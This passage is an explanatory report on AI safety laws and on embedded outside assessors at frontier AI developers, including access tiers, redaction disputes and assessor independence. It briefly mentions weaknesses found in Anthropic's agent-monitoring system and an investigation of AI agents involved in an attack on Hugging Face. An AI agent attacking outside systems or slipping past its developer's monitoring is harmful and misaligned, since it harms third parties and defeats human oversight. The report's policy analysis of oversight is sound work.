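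New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The incident-reporting rule can expose an unreleased model, but only if the model is involved in a serious incident.

Illinois' SB 315 relies more on outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the law's requirements. Large developers must publish a framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and they must hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its framework without publishing how capable its best model is.

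The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test their models and must send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office, which sees far more than the public does. The rules center on models placed on the European market, so many of them may not apply to a model that a company never offers to anyone. The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice.

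None of these laws would give an outside researcher a list of the models developers have trained, with dates and scores. Regulators could use the confidential reports to correct some mistaken beliefs about who is ahead, but the published data would still have the same gaps. An official who knew of a strong unreleased model might not be free to say so.

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary one-page White House accord that includes work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The accord does not specify how the auditor should do the work or what it may publish.

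### Embedded assessors and the case for secrecy

An embedded assessor works inside the developer's offices, with access to staff, documents and systems similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that embedded assessors can examine systems more deeply than remote testers, and that the arrangement can be more secure because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building.

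An embedded assessor's main advantage in investigating hidden capabilities is being able to find out which models exist. Someone given a single model to test cannot know whether it is the company's best, but an assessor who can read training records and talk to engineers could learn how many models the company finished, when each reached a given level of capability, and what happened to the ones it dropped. METR's autumn work at Anthropic came closest to this, since it included scores and training dates for models that nobody outside the company had used.

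Charnock and colleagues instead want assessors to begin with three areas: how companies monitor their internal agents, how they restrict them, and whether the models behave as intended throughout development. They mention compliance with future promises to slow AI progress as a possible extension. Even an excellent assessment limited to the three initial areas could leave the public unsure which companies had reached a given capability level.

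The first trials were short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. They could not send requests to the model involved. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the earlier data. If they had kept to the original two-day plan, they would have judged the incident on a partial record.

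Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The assessors would control the rest of the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. These rules would limit the most obvious form of selective disclosure, in which a company agrees to an assessment and then allows only the favourable findings to be published.

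Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer such terms at first. Reuters' sources said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October 2026, although their chief executives had publicly supported editorial independence the month before. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

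Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic had settled on by the middle of October. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. At the highest level, six METR employees have access like that of the company's own risk assessors, with similar publication rights. Even they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

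The rule at the lowest level could make the public record misleading. If several evaluators work at that level and Anthropic approves only some of their reports, readers will not know how many it blocked. Readers could account for the missing reports only if the company published how many assessments it had commissioned.

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR's concern is that AI may be advancing too quickly to control, so he argued that publication would worsen the danger METR was investigating. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work.

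The argument for secrecy is strong for training methods. A rival that learned which technique had produced most of the gain could copy it, and outsiders do not need that detail to know that a gain occurred. The argument is weaker for the scores and completion dates of unreleased models, which give rivals much less to copy. Outsiders could use them to correct estimates of holding times and of the gaps between companies. Publishing them several months late would reduce the remaining commercial harm. But some evidence about risk cannot be separated from the methods, and Reuters' sources describe disputes over such material.

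Assessors who visit two competitors could also leak ideas from one to the other. Companies have discussed having staff observe the assessors and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues list another option, a waiting period before an assessor can take certain other work. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material from most of its own staff. These precautions address many of the objections to giving assessors access, but do not settle what assessors should publish.

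Assessors may also hold back for reasons of their own. METR and Redwood Research said they had considered how their report on OpenAI might deter other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted it. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

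So far, the clearest commitments to host embedded assessors have come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies METR already tested most often. If other developers do not follow, outsiders will learn much more about the two best-documented companies and little about the rest. A count of developers known to have reached a given capability level internally would then include Anthropic and OpenAI first, whether or not they were the first to reach it.
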